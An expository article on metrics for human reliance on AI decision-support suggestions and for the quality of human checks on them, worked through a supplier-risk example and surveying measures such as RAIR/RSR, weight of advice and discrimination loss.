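# Measuring appropriate reliance and validation quality in AI decision-support systems

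## What it means to rely on an AI suggestion and to validate one

An AI decision-support system is software that suggests an answer and leaves a person to decide whether to follow it. For example, a bank's software predicts that an applicant will default, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives the usual reasons for not automating such decisions fully. In fields such as healthcare, finance and criminal justice, full automation raises safety, ethical and legal concerns, while people working without help can be slow and inaccurate.

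How well AI decision support works depends on how well people choose when to follow its suggestions. Researchers and organisations therefore try to measure whether people follow suggestions when they should and how well they check them before acting on them.

For example, a manufacturer buys parts from several hundred suppliers. Software analyzes each supplier's accounts, delivery records and press coverage and labels the supplier either "risky", meaning it will probably miss a major delivery within the year, or "safe". An analyst looks at each label and decides whether to arrange a second source. Both the software and the analyst can be wrong. The *ground truth* is the correct answer used to grade them both, in this case whether the supplier misses a major delivery within the year. Nobody knows it on the day of the decision.

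Many decisions lack even a delayed ground truth. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) deals with personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer. Most measures in this field, however, require that someone can eventually mark a suggestion right or wrong.

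### Trust and reliance

The analyst's trust in the software is different from her reliance on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition later work still quotes, describes *trust* as the attitude that a person or machine will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one is vulnerable. *Reliance* is the behaviour of adopting the software's suggestion in a decision.

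In Lee and See's model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but leave it switched off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option.

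In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425), leaving about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Some studies ask only about intentions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares two interfaces for industrial decision support, records "intended reliance", participants' stated willingness to use the system for later decisions. This is reasonable to ask, but an organisation that wants to know what its analysts do with suggestions has to look at their decisions.

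### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that the analyst adopts, is the easiest measure to count, but it is close to useless by itself. Suppose the software labels 100 suppliers and gets 90 right. Analyst A accepts the 90 correct labels and overturns the ten wrong ones. Analyst B also accepts 90, but she overturns ten correct labels and accepts all ten wrong ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but Analyst A ends with 100 correct decisions and Analyst B with 80, fewer than the software alone got right.

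Analyst B made two kinds of mistake in the same afternoon. *Over-reliance* is following a suggestion one should have rejected, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a suggestion one should have followed. *Automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine because one assumes it is more likely to be right, is one possible cause of over-reliance. Time pressure is another, as when an analyst accepts labels without checking them because she has forty more to review.

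A high acceptance rate does not show that people are relying on the software appropriately, even when the software is accurate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people who accept everything from an accurate system will perform well but are merely complying with it. These people would have accepted the system's errors just as readily.

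Appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on how often participants followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most of the advice is right, following slightly more of both kinds raises the score.

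### What makes reliance appropriate

*Appropriate reliance* roughly means following AI suggestions when that serves the decision and not otherwise. The usual way to make this precise is to grade each case by its result, so that accepting a correct suggestion is appropriate and accepting an incorrect one is not. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this "outcome-graded" reliance and think it is the wrong standard. They describe two loan applications with identical details, where the AI predicts that repayment problems are unlikely for both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the AI was appropriate for the first application and inappropriate for the second, though nobody could have told the two apart beforehand.

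Under their alternative, "strategy-graded" reliance, people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, and that decision is still a good one if the AI then makes a rare error. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) use a similar comparison in their definition, under which people should rely on a system where it is more accurate than humans.

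*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection: grading by outcome can lead to contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow the AI too little. But when researchers sort the mistakes by outcome, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong suggestions, which suggests people follow the AI too much. Guo and colleagues address this by separating how often people side with the AI from whether they pick the right cases to do so. They call the loss from picking the wrong cases *discrimination loss*. Analysts A and B accepted suggestions equally often and differ only in which ones they accepted.

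I would not throw outcome grading out, though.

An experimenter who knows the right answers can grade by outcome immediately, whereas grading by strategy requires an estimate of how accurate the person and the AI are on cases of that kind. Outcome grading also allows a fair comparison of two groups on the same cases because unforeseeable errors affect both groups, although those errors make a perfect score unattainable.

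How far people can improve depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern, from systematic ones, which a person can learn to spot. If all errors are random, people do best by always following the AI when it is better than they are on average, and never following it when it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors are systematic, as when the supplier software makes errors on firms that have recently changed their name.

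Most of these systems are built in the hope of *complementarity*, where the person and AI together decide better than either does alone. Schemmer and colleagues use this as their test of appropriate reliance, but Fok and Weld separate the two concepts because complementarity describes the team's results and reliance describes the person's behaviour. In their example, Avery and Blake sort images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose answers they can check perfectly. Both rely on it equally well, accepting its correct answers and otherwise working alone, but Avery, who is 80% accurate unaided, reaches 82%, while Blake goes from 50% to 55%.

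### The judge, the advisor and the first answer

Psychologists were studying advice between people long before AI was involved. Much of the AI research borrows its method from the judge-advisor system, which goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). One participant, the judge, makes the decision. The advisor makes a recommendation but has no vote. In the AI version, software is the advisor.

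In experiments with a *sequential protocol*, participants answer first, then see the AI's suggestion and may revise their answer. For instance, Schemmer and colleagues had participants classify a hotel review as genuine or deceptive and rate their confidence before seeing the AI's classification. In a *concurrent protocol*, the suggestion is on the screen from the start. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, with some using both.

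The first answer matters because an accepted suggestion may not have changed the analyst's decision. If she would have marked the supplier as risky anyway, her agreement with the software is not evidence that she relied on it. The table, adapted from Raees and Papangelis, lists the eight possible patterns and shows how two common approaches classify them.

| First answer | AI suggestion | Final answer | Without the first answer | With the first answer |
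|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Excluded |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Excluded |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Excluded |
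| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Excluded |

In the top row, the person was wrong before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the AI made the same mistake. If a study doesn't collect the person's first answer, this case looks like over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, leave out all four patterns in which the person and the AI agree at the outset. Guo and colleagues' *reliance level* also uses only disagreements, and is the share of them in which the person goes with the AI.

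Collecting this information has a drawback, because it can change how the analyst works. An analyst who must choose a label herself first has to think about the supplier, while one who sees the suggested label first may start from it and think little further. Workplace tools often show the suggestion straight away, and nobody records what the analyst would have decided without it. Once a company knows which labels were wrong, it can count how many of them its analysts accepted, but it cannot tell from those counts whether the software changed anyone's mind.

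### From autopilots to AI advice

People worried about following machines too much or too little before modern AI. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, called overreliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*, and researchers still use both terms. They also defined *abuse*, which is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people who have to work with the result.

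They observed that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often produce them by overlooking how rare the problem is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suppliers are risky, and that the supplier software catches all 20 but also flags a tenth of the 980 safe ones. The analyst receives 118 warnings, of which 98 are false. She may well stop reading them and so miss the 20 risky suppliers.

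In their 2004 review, Lee and See discussed both failures and made appropriate reliance the aim of design. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See wanted trust to match a machine's abilities, which they called calibration, and to vary with those abilities, which they called resolution. An analyst's trust in the supplier software can be about right overall but have poor resolution if the analyst trusts it equally on large listed companies and on firms founded last year.

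The analyst faces a new choice with every label, whereas a ship's crew leaves a navigation system running for hours. AI advice therefore suits judge-advisor experiments, and studies of this kind multiplied around 2020. Lai and colleagues searched conference proceedings from 2018 to 2021 and found studies of people working with AI on loan approvals, sales forecasts, medical diagnoses and predictions of rearrest. According to Schemmer and colleagues, earlier research mostly aimed to make people accept more advice, while a newer line of work examined whether they could tell good advice from bad.

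### Two meanings of validation

Before the manufacturer starts using its software, it should test the software on past suppliers and count the errors. People call this validating the tool, and it produces a figure such as "right about 90 suppliers in 100". But the analyst can't tell from that figure whether the label in front of her is wrong. From here on, *validation* means her check of that one suggestion before she acts on it.

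Both kinds of validation are needed, because even a thorough test before release leaves errors for the doctor to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues list a doctor following an incorrect AI diagnosis separately from a hospital adopting AI diagnostics without adequate verification protocols.

How hard it is to check a suggestion depends heavily on what the tool shows. Fok and Weld, who use "verification" to mean determining whether an answer is correct, illustrate this with a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to confirm it. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it instead. Tracing can confirm that a way out exists, but a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that no other path exists. In the supplier case, the analyst can open and read a linked insolvency notice. A list of the factors that weighed most in the software's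 calculation describes how the software reached the label, and she may find that list plausible even when the label is wrong.

Even an easy check helps only if someone does it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Looking up the cases would have shown that they didn't exist.

There is no standard definition of how good such a check is. Here, *validation quality* means how well the check separates wrong suggestions from right ones, what evidence it uses, and how long it takes. Measuring separation requires both the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer catches and the share of right ones that she rejects by mistake, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Evidence matters because a reviewer who guesses correctly once may not do so again. Time matters because an analyst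 who spends two days redoing the software's work from scratch may catch all its mistakes, but the software has then saved her no time.

Records of decisions alone rarely show whether someone validated an AI suggestion before accepting it. Two analysts can accept the same correct label, one after reading the supplier's accounts and the other without opening the file, and the log will contain the same entry for both.

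## Metrics for reliance

Suppose the analyst labels 1,000 suppliers as risky or safe, then sees the software's labels and gives a final answer for each. A year later, the manufacturer can grade every label. The analyst's first answer and the software's label were both right for 650 suppliers and both wrong for 50. Only the software's label was right for 200, and only the analyst's first answer was right for 100.

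Since there are only two possible labels, she and the software disagreed about 300 suppliers and agreed about 700. Where they agreed, she kept her answer. Of the 200 suppliers that only the software had labeled correctly, she switched to the correct label for 140 and kept her wrong label for 60. Of the 100 that only she had labeled correctly, she kept her label for 40 and switched to the wrong one for 60.

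She ends with 650 + 140 + 40 = 830 correct answers, or 83%. She would have scored 75% alone, and the software scores 85% alone. The software helped her, but she would have done better by copying all its labels. Whether she relied on it too much or too little depends on the metric.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The *agreement fraction* is the share of final answers that match the AI's.

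Agreement fraction = 900 / 1,000 = 90%

Eight of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report the agreement fraction. Its weakness is that it includes cases where the person had already given the same answer before seeing the AI's label, as the analyst had for 700 of the 900 suppliers on which she matched it. The *switch fraction* excludes these by counting only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first.

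Switch fraction = 200 / 300 = 67%

When there are only two possible answers, this equals the reliance level. Dividing by all 1,000 decisions instead would give 20%, so readers have to check which denominator a paper uses. Both fractions can be calculated without a correct answer, so they can be used for questions that have none. For the same reason, they can't separate the analyst's 140 good switches from her 60 bad ones.

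Some advice is a number, and a person can move part of the way towards it. Psychologists measure this with the *weight of advice*.

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If an analyst expects a delivery to be 10 days late, the software predicts 30, and she settles on 25, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it fully. (Raees and Papangelis invert the fraction in their appendix, which would give 1.33 here.) The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice.

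Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, object that the weight of advice measures how much advice people take, not whether the advice was good. If the delivery turns out to be 12 days late, the analyst was wrong to move the estimate to 25, but the weight is still 0.75. With labels such as "risky" and "safe", each disagreement scores zero or one, so the average weight equals the switch fraction.

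### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

The usual next step is to bring in the correct answers and calculate two error rates.

Over-reliance rate = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions = 110 / 150 = 73%

Under-reliance rate = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions = 60 / 850 = 7%

Neither rate requires a first answer. By these figures the analyst looks like a severe over-relier who hardly ever rejects good advice.

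Both figures are somewhat misleading. Of the 110 wrong labels she accepted, 50 matched mistakes she had already made, so the software did not cause those errors. The under-reliance rate is low mainly because 650 of the 850 right labels confirmed what she already thought. She rejected 30% of the 200 that could have corrected her. If the manufacturer added another 1,000 easy suppliers that everyone labels correctly, her under-reliance rate would fall from 7% to about 3% without any change in how she handles disagreements.

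The names of these rates are also not standardized. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct first answers abandoned because of wrong advice, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. For the same analyst, that gives 60/300, or 20%. Their under-reliance rate has the same denominator and also comes to 20%. Depending on the formulas used, her over-reliance rate is therefore either ten times her under-reliance rate or equal to it. Comparing published over-reliance rates without checking the formulas is close to meaningless.

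### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues use separate measures for two kinds of disagreement between a person and an AI. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right, and *relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the reverse.

RAIR = switches to the right answer / cases where only the AI was right = 140 / 200 = 70%

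RSR = right answers kept / cases where only the person was right = 40 / 100 = 40%

Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. If her final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she rejects the shared answer, "reliance" may not be the right word. They also see an ethical difference between a person who abandons a correct answer because of the AI's advice and one who could not have solved the case anyway. The over-reliance rate of 73% combines both, whereas RSR includes only the analyst's 60 abandoned correct answers.

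Together with the four starting counts, the two measures determine final accuracy, as long as the person never changes an answer that the AI shares:

Final accuracy = 65% + (70% × 20%) + (40% × 10%) = 83%

The AI and the analyst were both right on 65% of suppliers, only the AI was right on 20%, and only the analyst was right on 10%. Raising her RAIR by ten percentage points would add two points of accuracy, while raising her RSR by ten would add one, because RAIR applies to the 20% and RSR to the 10%.

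The two measures have no obvious pass mark. In their 2022 paper, Schemmer and colleagues compared each with random choice and called reliance appropriate when both were above that threshold, which is 50% if random choice means a coin toss between the two answers. An RSR below the threshold meant over-reliance, so the analyst, at 40%, over-relies. She also fails their later test, complementarity, because 83% is less than 85%, but failing it does not show whether she followed the software too often or too seldom.

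A fixed threshold of 50% for each measure also obscures the relationship between them. If someone switches at random 80% of the time, their RAIR will be about 80% and their RSR about 20%. The two will add up to about 100% at any rate of random switching. The analyst's RAIR and RSR add up to 110%, so she can tell good advice from bad slightly better than chance. Reporting only one of the two is therefore risky, since an interface that raises RAIR by ten points and lowers RSR by ten has only made people switch more.

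Five studies in Raees and Papangelis's review combine the two measures into accuracy on initial disagreements, which is (140 + 40)/300, or 60%, for the analyst. A single figure is convenient, but someone who switched to the AI's answer every time would score 67%.

RAIR and RSR require participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Both metrics also need enough disagreements, with the AI right in some and the participant right in others. In a short experiment, a participant may give only two or three correct answers that the AI contradicts, so one changed decision moves her RSR by a half or a third. If she has no such cases, her RSR is undefined.

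### Eight patterns and three views

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) uses the eight patterns of first answer, advice and final answer to measure technological dominance, its term for the influence of an AI system on human judgment. This influence can be harmful (automation bias) or helpful ("algorithm appreciation").

Raees and Papangelis call this the dominance view. They distinguish it from the traditional view, which uses only the advice and the final answer, and from Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view. Of their 22 studies, ten take the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) made the same comparison earlier in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. The table adds the analyst's 1,000 cases. The three digits in each pattern show whether the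 first answer, the advice and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0).

| Pattern | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 50 | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
| 001 | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| 010 | 60 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 011 | 140 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
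| 100 | 60 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| 101 | 40 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 110 | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| 111 | 650 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |

Definitions of "over-reliance" conflict badly in row 011, where the analyst was wrong, the software was right and she switched to its answer. Under the dominance view, this is beneficial over-reliance, but elsewhere the term means a mistake.

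The dominance view summarises the four disagreement patterns in two odds ratios, and Casolin and colleagues give the formulas. The odds of a pattern are the number of cases that show it divided by the number that do not.

Automation bias = odds of 100 / odds of 101 = (60/940) / (40/960) = 1.53

Detrimental algorithmic aversion = odds of 010 / odds of 011 = (60/940) / (140/860) = 0.39

An automation-bias ratio above 1 means that, when given wrong advice, the person gave up right answers more often than she kept them. This happens exactly when RSR is below 50%. An aversion ratio above 1 means that she refused corrections more often than she accepted them, which happens exactly when RAIR is below 50%. Both ratios therefore indicate a problem in the same cases as the fixed 50% threshold.

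The sizes of the ratios are harder to interpret because the formulas include all 1,000 cases. Without the 700 agreements, the aversion ratio would be 0.29 instead of 0.39, even though the analyst's behavior in the disagreements would be the same.

*Calibrating Reliance*, a later paper on medical diagnosis by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, proposes a single appropriate-reliance score that again includes cases where the person and the AI agree. The score counts every 011, 101 and 001 case, but it counts a 111 case only if the person became more confident after seeing the advice, and a 000 case only if she became less confident. This count is divided by the total number of cases. The paper suggests that a score under 30% is poor and that one under 20% calls for corrective measures.

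The analyst's score could be anywhere from 18% to 88%, depending on how her confidence changed on the 700 suppliers where she and the software agreed. If she was already certain about the easy ones and could not become more confident, she might score below the 20% line even though she got 83% of her answers right. The score seems to measure changes in confidence at least as much as reliance.

### Separating how often from in which cases

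Guo and colleagues start from a narrower decision, in which the decision-maker must choose between the analyst's first answer and the software's label for each supplier. Her reliance level is 67%, as calculated above.

Guo and colleagues compare a real decision-maker with an imaginary rational one who knows how likely each recommendation is to be right, given everything visible in a case. If the rational decision-maker had to choose one source for all 1,000 suppliers without opening any files, she would choose the AI and score 85%. This score is the *rational baseline*. The *rational benchmark* is her score when she can look at each file and both recommendations before choosing. It cannot exceed 95% here, because both recommendations are wrong for 50 suppliers. The appropriate level of reliance is how often she follows the AI when she achieves the benchmark score. A real person who follows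 the AI more often than that over-relies on it, and one who follows it less often under-relies.

Whether the analyst relies on the software appropriately depends on what information the files contain. Suppose first that nothing in a file helps determine whether the analyst or the software is right. The software is right in two thirds of the disagreements, so the best policy is always to follow it. The benchmark is then 85%, the appropriate reliance level is 100%, and the analyst, at 67%, under-relies.

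Suppose a careful reader can always tell from the file whether the software or the analyst is right. She would follow the software for the 200 suppliers where it is right and keep the analyst's answer for the other 100, scoring 95%. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 200/300, the same as the analyst's. The analyst follows the software as often as she should, but for the wrong suppliers.

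Most real files probably lie in between. Suppose 60 of the 300 disagreements concern firms that have recently changed their name, and the analyst is right about 50 of these and the software about ten. Of the other 240, the software is right about 190. The best policy is to keep the analyst's answer for renamed firms and follow the software for the rest. This gives 650 + 50 + 190 = 890 correct answers, or 89%, at a reliance level of 80%.

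To divide the analyst's shortfall into its two parts, Guo and colleagues calculate the best score the rational decision-maker could reach if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the analyst did. She ranks the disagreements by how much more likely the AI is to be right than the analyst, then follows the AI from the top of the list until she has used her 200 switches. They call this score the *mis-reliant rational benchmark*.

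Reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual score) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

The table gives both losses in percentage points, before the division.

| What the file reveals | Rational benchmark | Appropriate reliance level | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
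|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 100% | 81.7% | 3.3 points | −1.3 points |
| Whether the firm changed its name | 89% | 80% | 86.7% | 2.3 points | 3.7 points |
| Who is right | 95% | 67% | 95% | 0 points | 12 points |

A negative discrimination loss should be impossible, because nobody can expect to beat a perfect user of the same information. The 81.7% in the top row is the analyst's average score if she switched at random in two thirds of disagreements. She scored 83%, so either the files did reveal something or she was lucky. Luck is plausible, since random switching would score at least 83% about one time in twenty.

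The division expresses each loss as a share of the largest gain over the better source that careful case-by-case choice could achieve. In the middle row that gain is four points, so her reliance loss is 58% and her discrimination loss is 92%. They add up to more than 100% because she scores below the baseline. In the top row the benchmark equals the baseline, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

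Guo and colleagues measure losses in score because a gap between two reliance levels may lower the score a lot or hardly at all. If the analyst and the software were both no better than guessing, she would do equally badly whether she always followed it or never did. Choosing the wrong source also matters little when the two are about equally likely to be right. The score can also be something other than accuracy. For example, the manufacturer could treat missing a risky supplier as ten times as bad as adding an unnecessary second source, which might change the appropriate reliance level. RAIR and RSR give both mistakes equal weight.

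The two losses suggest different remedies. If the analyst follows the software too seldom, it might help to tell them that the software is right in two thirds of their disagreements. If the analyst follows it in the wrong cases, a warning about renamed firms would probably help more. Guo and colleagues caution that a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other. Explanations can bring a real analyst closer to the benchmark but cannot raise it, because they add nothing to what a perfect user would already get from the file and the label.

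The framework assumes that people can make their own prediction for each case and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. Someone who ignores the software, or copies it without forming a view, breaks one of these assumptions, so her reliance level does not describe a choice between two recommendations. The framework also does not cover numerical estimates, where a person can choose a value between her own estimate and the AI's. An analyst may misjudge either the software's chances of being right or her own, and discrimination loss combines these two failures, which may need different treatment.

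Estimating the benchmark is the hardest part in practice because researchers rarely know how much a case reveals about its outcome and have to estimate this from the experiment. Guo and colleagues illustrate the problem with 200 people who each judge 20 defendants, giving 4,000 observations. If every case is different, each has only one known outcome, and an algorithm that treats those outcomes as predictable is using hindsight. This makes the benchmark too high, so they use it as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases into clusters, find the better source for each cluster, and check the expected scores on held-out data. They repeat the calculations on random resamples of the observations to show how uncertain the results are.

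In the supplier example, the upper bound would be 95%, and putting all 300 disagreements into one cluster would give 85%. These are the bottom and top rows of the table, so the analyst's problem could be entirely discrimination under one bound and under-reliance under the other. Guo and colleagues mainly used the upper bound to reanalyse three published experiments, but report that the clustered version supported the same conclusions.

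### How reliance limits accuracy

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for tools that don't record the person's first answer. It needs only three figures: the AI's accuracy, the final accuracy, and *adherence*, the share of all recommendations that the person accepts. For the analyst, these are 85%, 83% and 90%.

When there are only two possible answers, the three figures are enough to calculate how often she accepted or overrode right and wrong labels. She accepted right labels in (83 + 90 + 85 − 100)/2, or 79%, of the 1,000 cases. So she accepted wrong labels in 11% of cases, overrode wrong ones in 4% and overrode right ones in 6%. Her over-reliance rate is 11/15, or 73%, and her under-reliance rate is 6/85, or 7%, the same as before. A company could therefore calculate these rates from three totals without tracing individual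 decisions.

For a given AI accuracy, adherence (the share of AI recommendations a person follows) sets the highest and lowest accuracy that person can reach. An analyst who follows 90% of an AI's 1,000 binary labels overrides 100 of them. If the AI is 85% accurate, she scores 95% when all 100 overridden labels are wrong and 75% when all 100 are right. Schoeffer and colleagues measure the quality of reliance, Q, by where a person's accuracy falls between these limits.

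Q = (83 − 75) / (95 − 75) = 0.40

Someone who accepts 90% of labels without being able to tell right from wrong would score (90% × 85%) + (10% × 15%), or 78%. This blind overriding scores lower than the 81.7% for random switching because it rejects many labels that the person would have agreed with. In random switching, she overrides only labels that differ from her own first answer, which are wrong more often. Of the analyst's five-point lead over blind overriding, 3.7 points come from having a first answer of her own and only 1.3 from choosing well among the disagreements.

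Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance as adhering to the AI's advice at a rate higher than its accuracy. By this standard the analyst over-relies, since she accepted 90% of the software's labels and only 85% were correct. The software made 150 errors and she overrode only 100 labels, so she must have accepted at least 50 errors. The arithmetic is correct, but the standard requires her to catch every error, including the 50 that she had made herself.

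A person's acceptance rate can help show whether she can improve on the AI at all. To do so, she has to override more wrong recommendations than right ones. An analyst who overrode 40 wrong recommendations and 60 right ones, for example, finished two percentage points below the AI. If the AI is 85% accurate, anyone who accepts 70% of its recommendations or fewer cannot beat it, however well she chooses. A high acceptance rate doesn't rule out improvement in the same way, since someone who accepts 95% can still beat the AI if most of her overrides are correct.

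Accuracy alone can also hide opposite changes in behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who accept half its recommendations at random, scoring 50%. One kind of explanation leads them to accept only 30% of recommendations, all of them right. Another leads them to accept 90%, and the 10% they override are all right. Both groups now score 60%, although the first rejects every wrong recommendation and the second rejects none.

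In small samples, people can beat the AI by luck. If an AI gets seven of ten cases right and a person overrides three of its recommendations at random, the person will be more accurate than the AI about 18% of the time. A few good results from a pilot are therefore weak evidence that reviewers improve accuracy.

Another problem with Q is that its formula includes the AI's accuracy, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe Q as independent of that accuracy and therefore suited to comparing studies. If the software were 80% accurate and the analyst's adherence and final accuracy stayed the same, her Q would rise from 0.40 to 0.65.

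### Grading by outcome or by what people could know

Suppose again that the supplier files give no indication of who is right, and that a second analyst always follows the software. Her accuracy is 85%, the highest anyone could expect. But because she accepts all 150 wrong labels, her RSR is zero and her over-reliance rate is 100%, the worst possible values. These measures therefore rank her below the first analyst, whose accuracy is two percentage points lower.

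Fok and Weld's objection to grading decisions by their outcomes applies here. The second analyst decided well on the information she had, but the first gets credit for 40 correct answers that she kept even though they were probably wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues are aware of the difficulty and limit their discussion to AI systems with a significant share of systematic errors, where their approach is defensible. But RAIR and RSR do not measure how many of the errors anyone could have recognised, so an RSR of 40% may reflect carelessness in one task and impressive judgement in another.

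Grading by what people could know avoids this unfairness but requires deciding whose knowledge to use. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker draws every useful inference from a file and knows exactly how often each source is right in similar cases. The analyst learns the outcome a year later, if at all, and may never have been told how often the software is right when it disagrees with her. That benchmark can therefore penalize her for not using a pattern that only someone with all 1,000 outcomes could have found.

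The choice of metric should depend on its purpose. RAIR and RSR work well for comparing two interfaces on the same cases when researchers randomly assign people to the interfaces. They are poor evidence that an individual analyst relies on the software too much, because that judgment requires an estimate of what she could have seen in the file. Since the benchmark can shift considerably, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure.

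Researchers should publish the counts for all eight patterns so that anyone can recalculate the agreement fraction, the error rates, RAIR, RSR and the odds ratios with whichever denominator they prefer. The rational benchmark also requires the individual cases, because the counts don't include what was in the files.

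## Metrics for validation

An analyst checks the software's labels for errors, much as a baggage screener checks bags for weapons. Wrong labels are her targets, and she reports one by rejecting it.

### Caught errors and needless rejections

In the running example, the software gave 150 wrong labels and 850 right ones. The analyst rejected 40 of the wrong labels and 60 of the right ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
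|---|---|---|
| Catch rate: share of wrong labels that she rejects | 40 / 150 | 27% |
| False rejection rate: share of right labels that she rejects | 60 / 850 | 7% |
| Justified rejections: share of her rejections that hit a wrong label | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Remaining errors: share of accepted labels that are wrong | 110 / 900 | 12.2% |

Her catch rate is 100% minus her over-reliance rate of 73%, or 27%, and her false rejection rate is the same as her under-reliance rate. Either rate can change with little effect on overall accuracy. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that with one form of AI help, people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong was 20.6% instead of 36.7%, although their accuracy across all questions was less than a percentage point lower.

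The analyst's review slightly increased the number of wrong decisions. There are only two labels, so each correct label she rejected became a wrong decision. She accepted 110 wrong labels and rejected 60 correct ones, for a total of 170 wrong decisions, or 17%, against 15% if nobody had reviewed anything. The error rate was 12.2% among the labels she accepted, compared with 15% among all labels, so a manufacturer that looked only at accepted labels would conclude that her review had helped.

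The result also depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose the analyst passes rejected labels to a colleague who investigates them and always reaches the right answer. The 60 needless rejections then take up the colleague's time but cause no errors, and only 11% of final decisions are wrong.

Evaluations should report review time alongside these rates, because a reviewer can finish fastest by accepting everything. If each check takes six minutes, the analyst spends 100 hours on 1,000 labels, or two and a half hours per caught error.

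### Skill and willingness to reject

An analyst who checks an AI's labels, and whose manager complains about missed errors, can respond by rejecting more labels of every kind. She will catch more errors but also reject more correct labels, and she will be no better at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory, a standard model in the psychology of perception, measures this ability separately from her overall tendency to reject. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to checking tasks in tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant.

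In this model, every label arouses some suspicion. Wrong labels arouse more on average, but some right labels arouse more than some wrong ones. The analyst rejects a label when her suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong labels and for right ones, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is how far her threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages.

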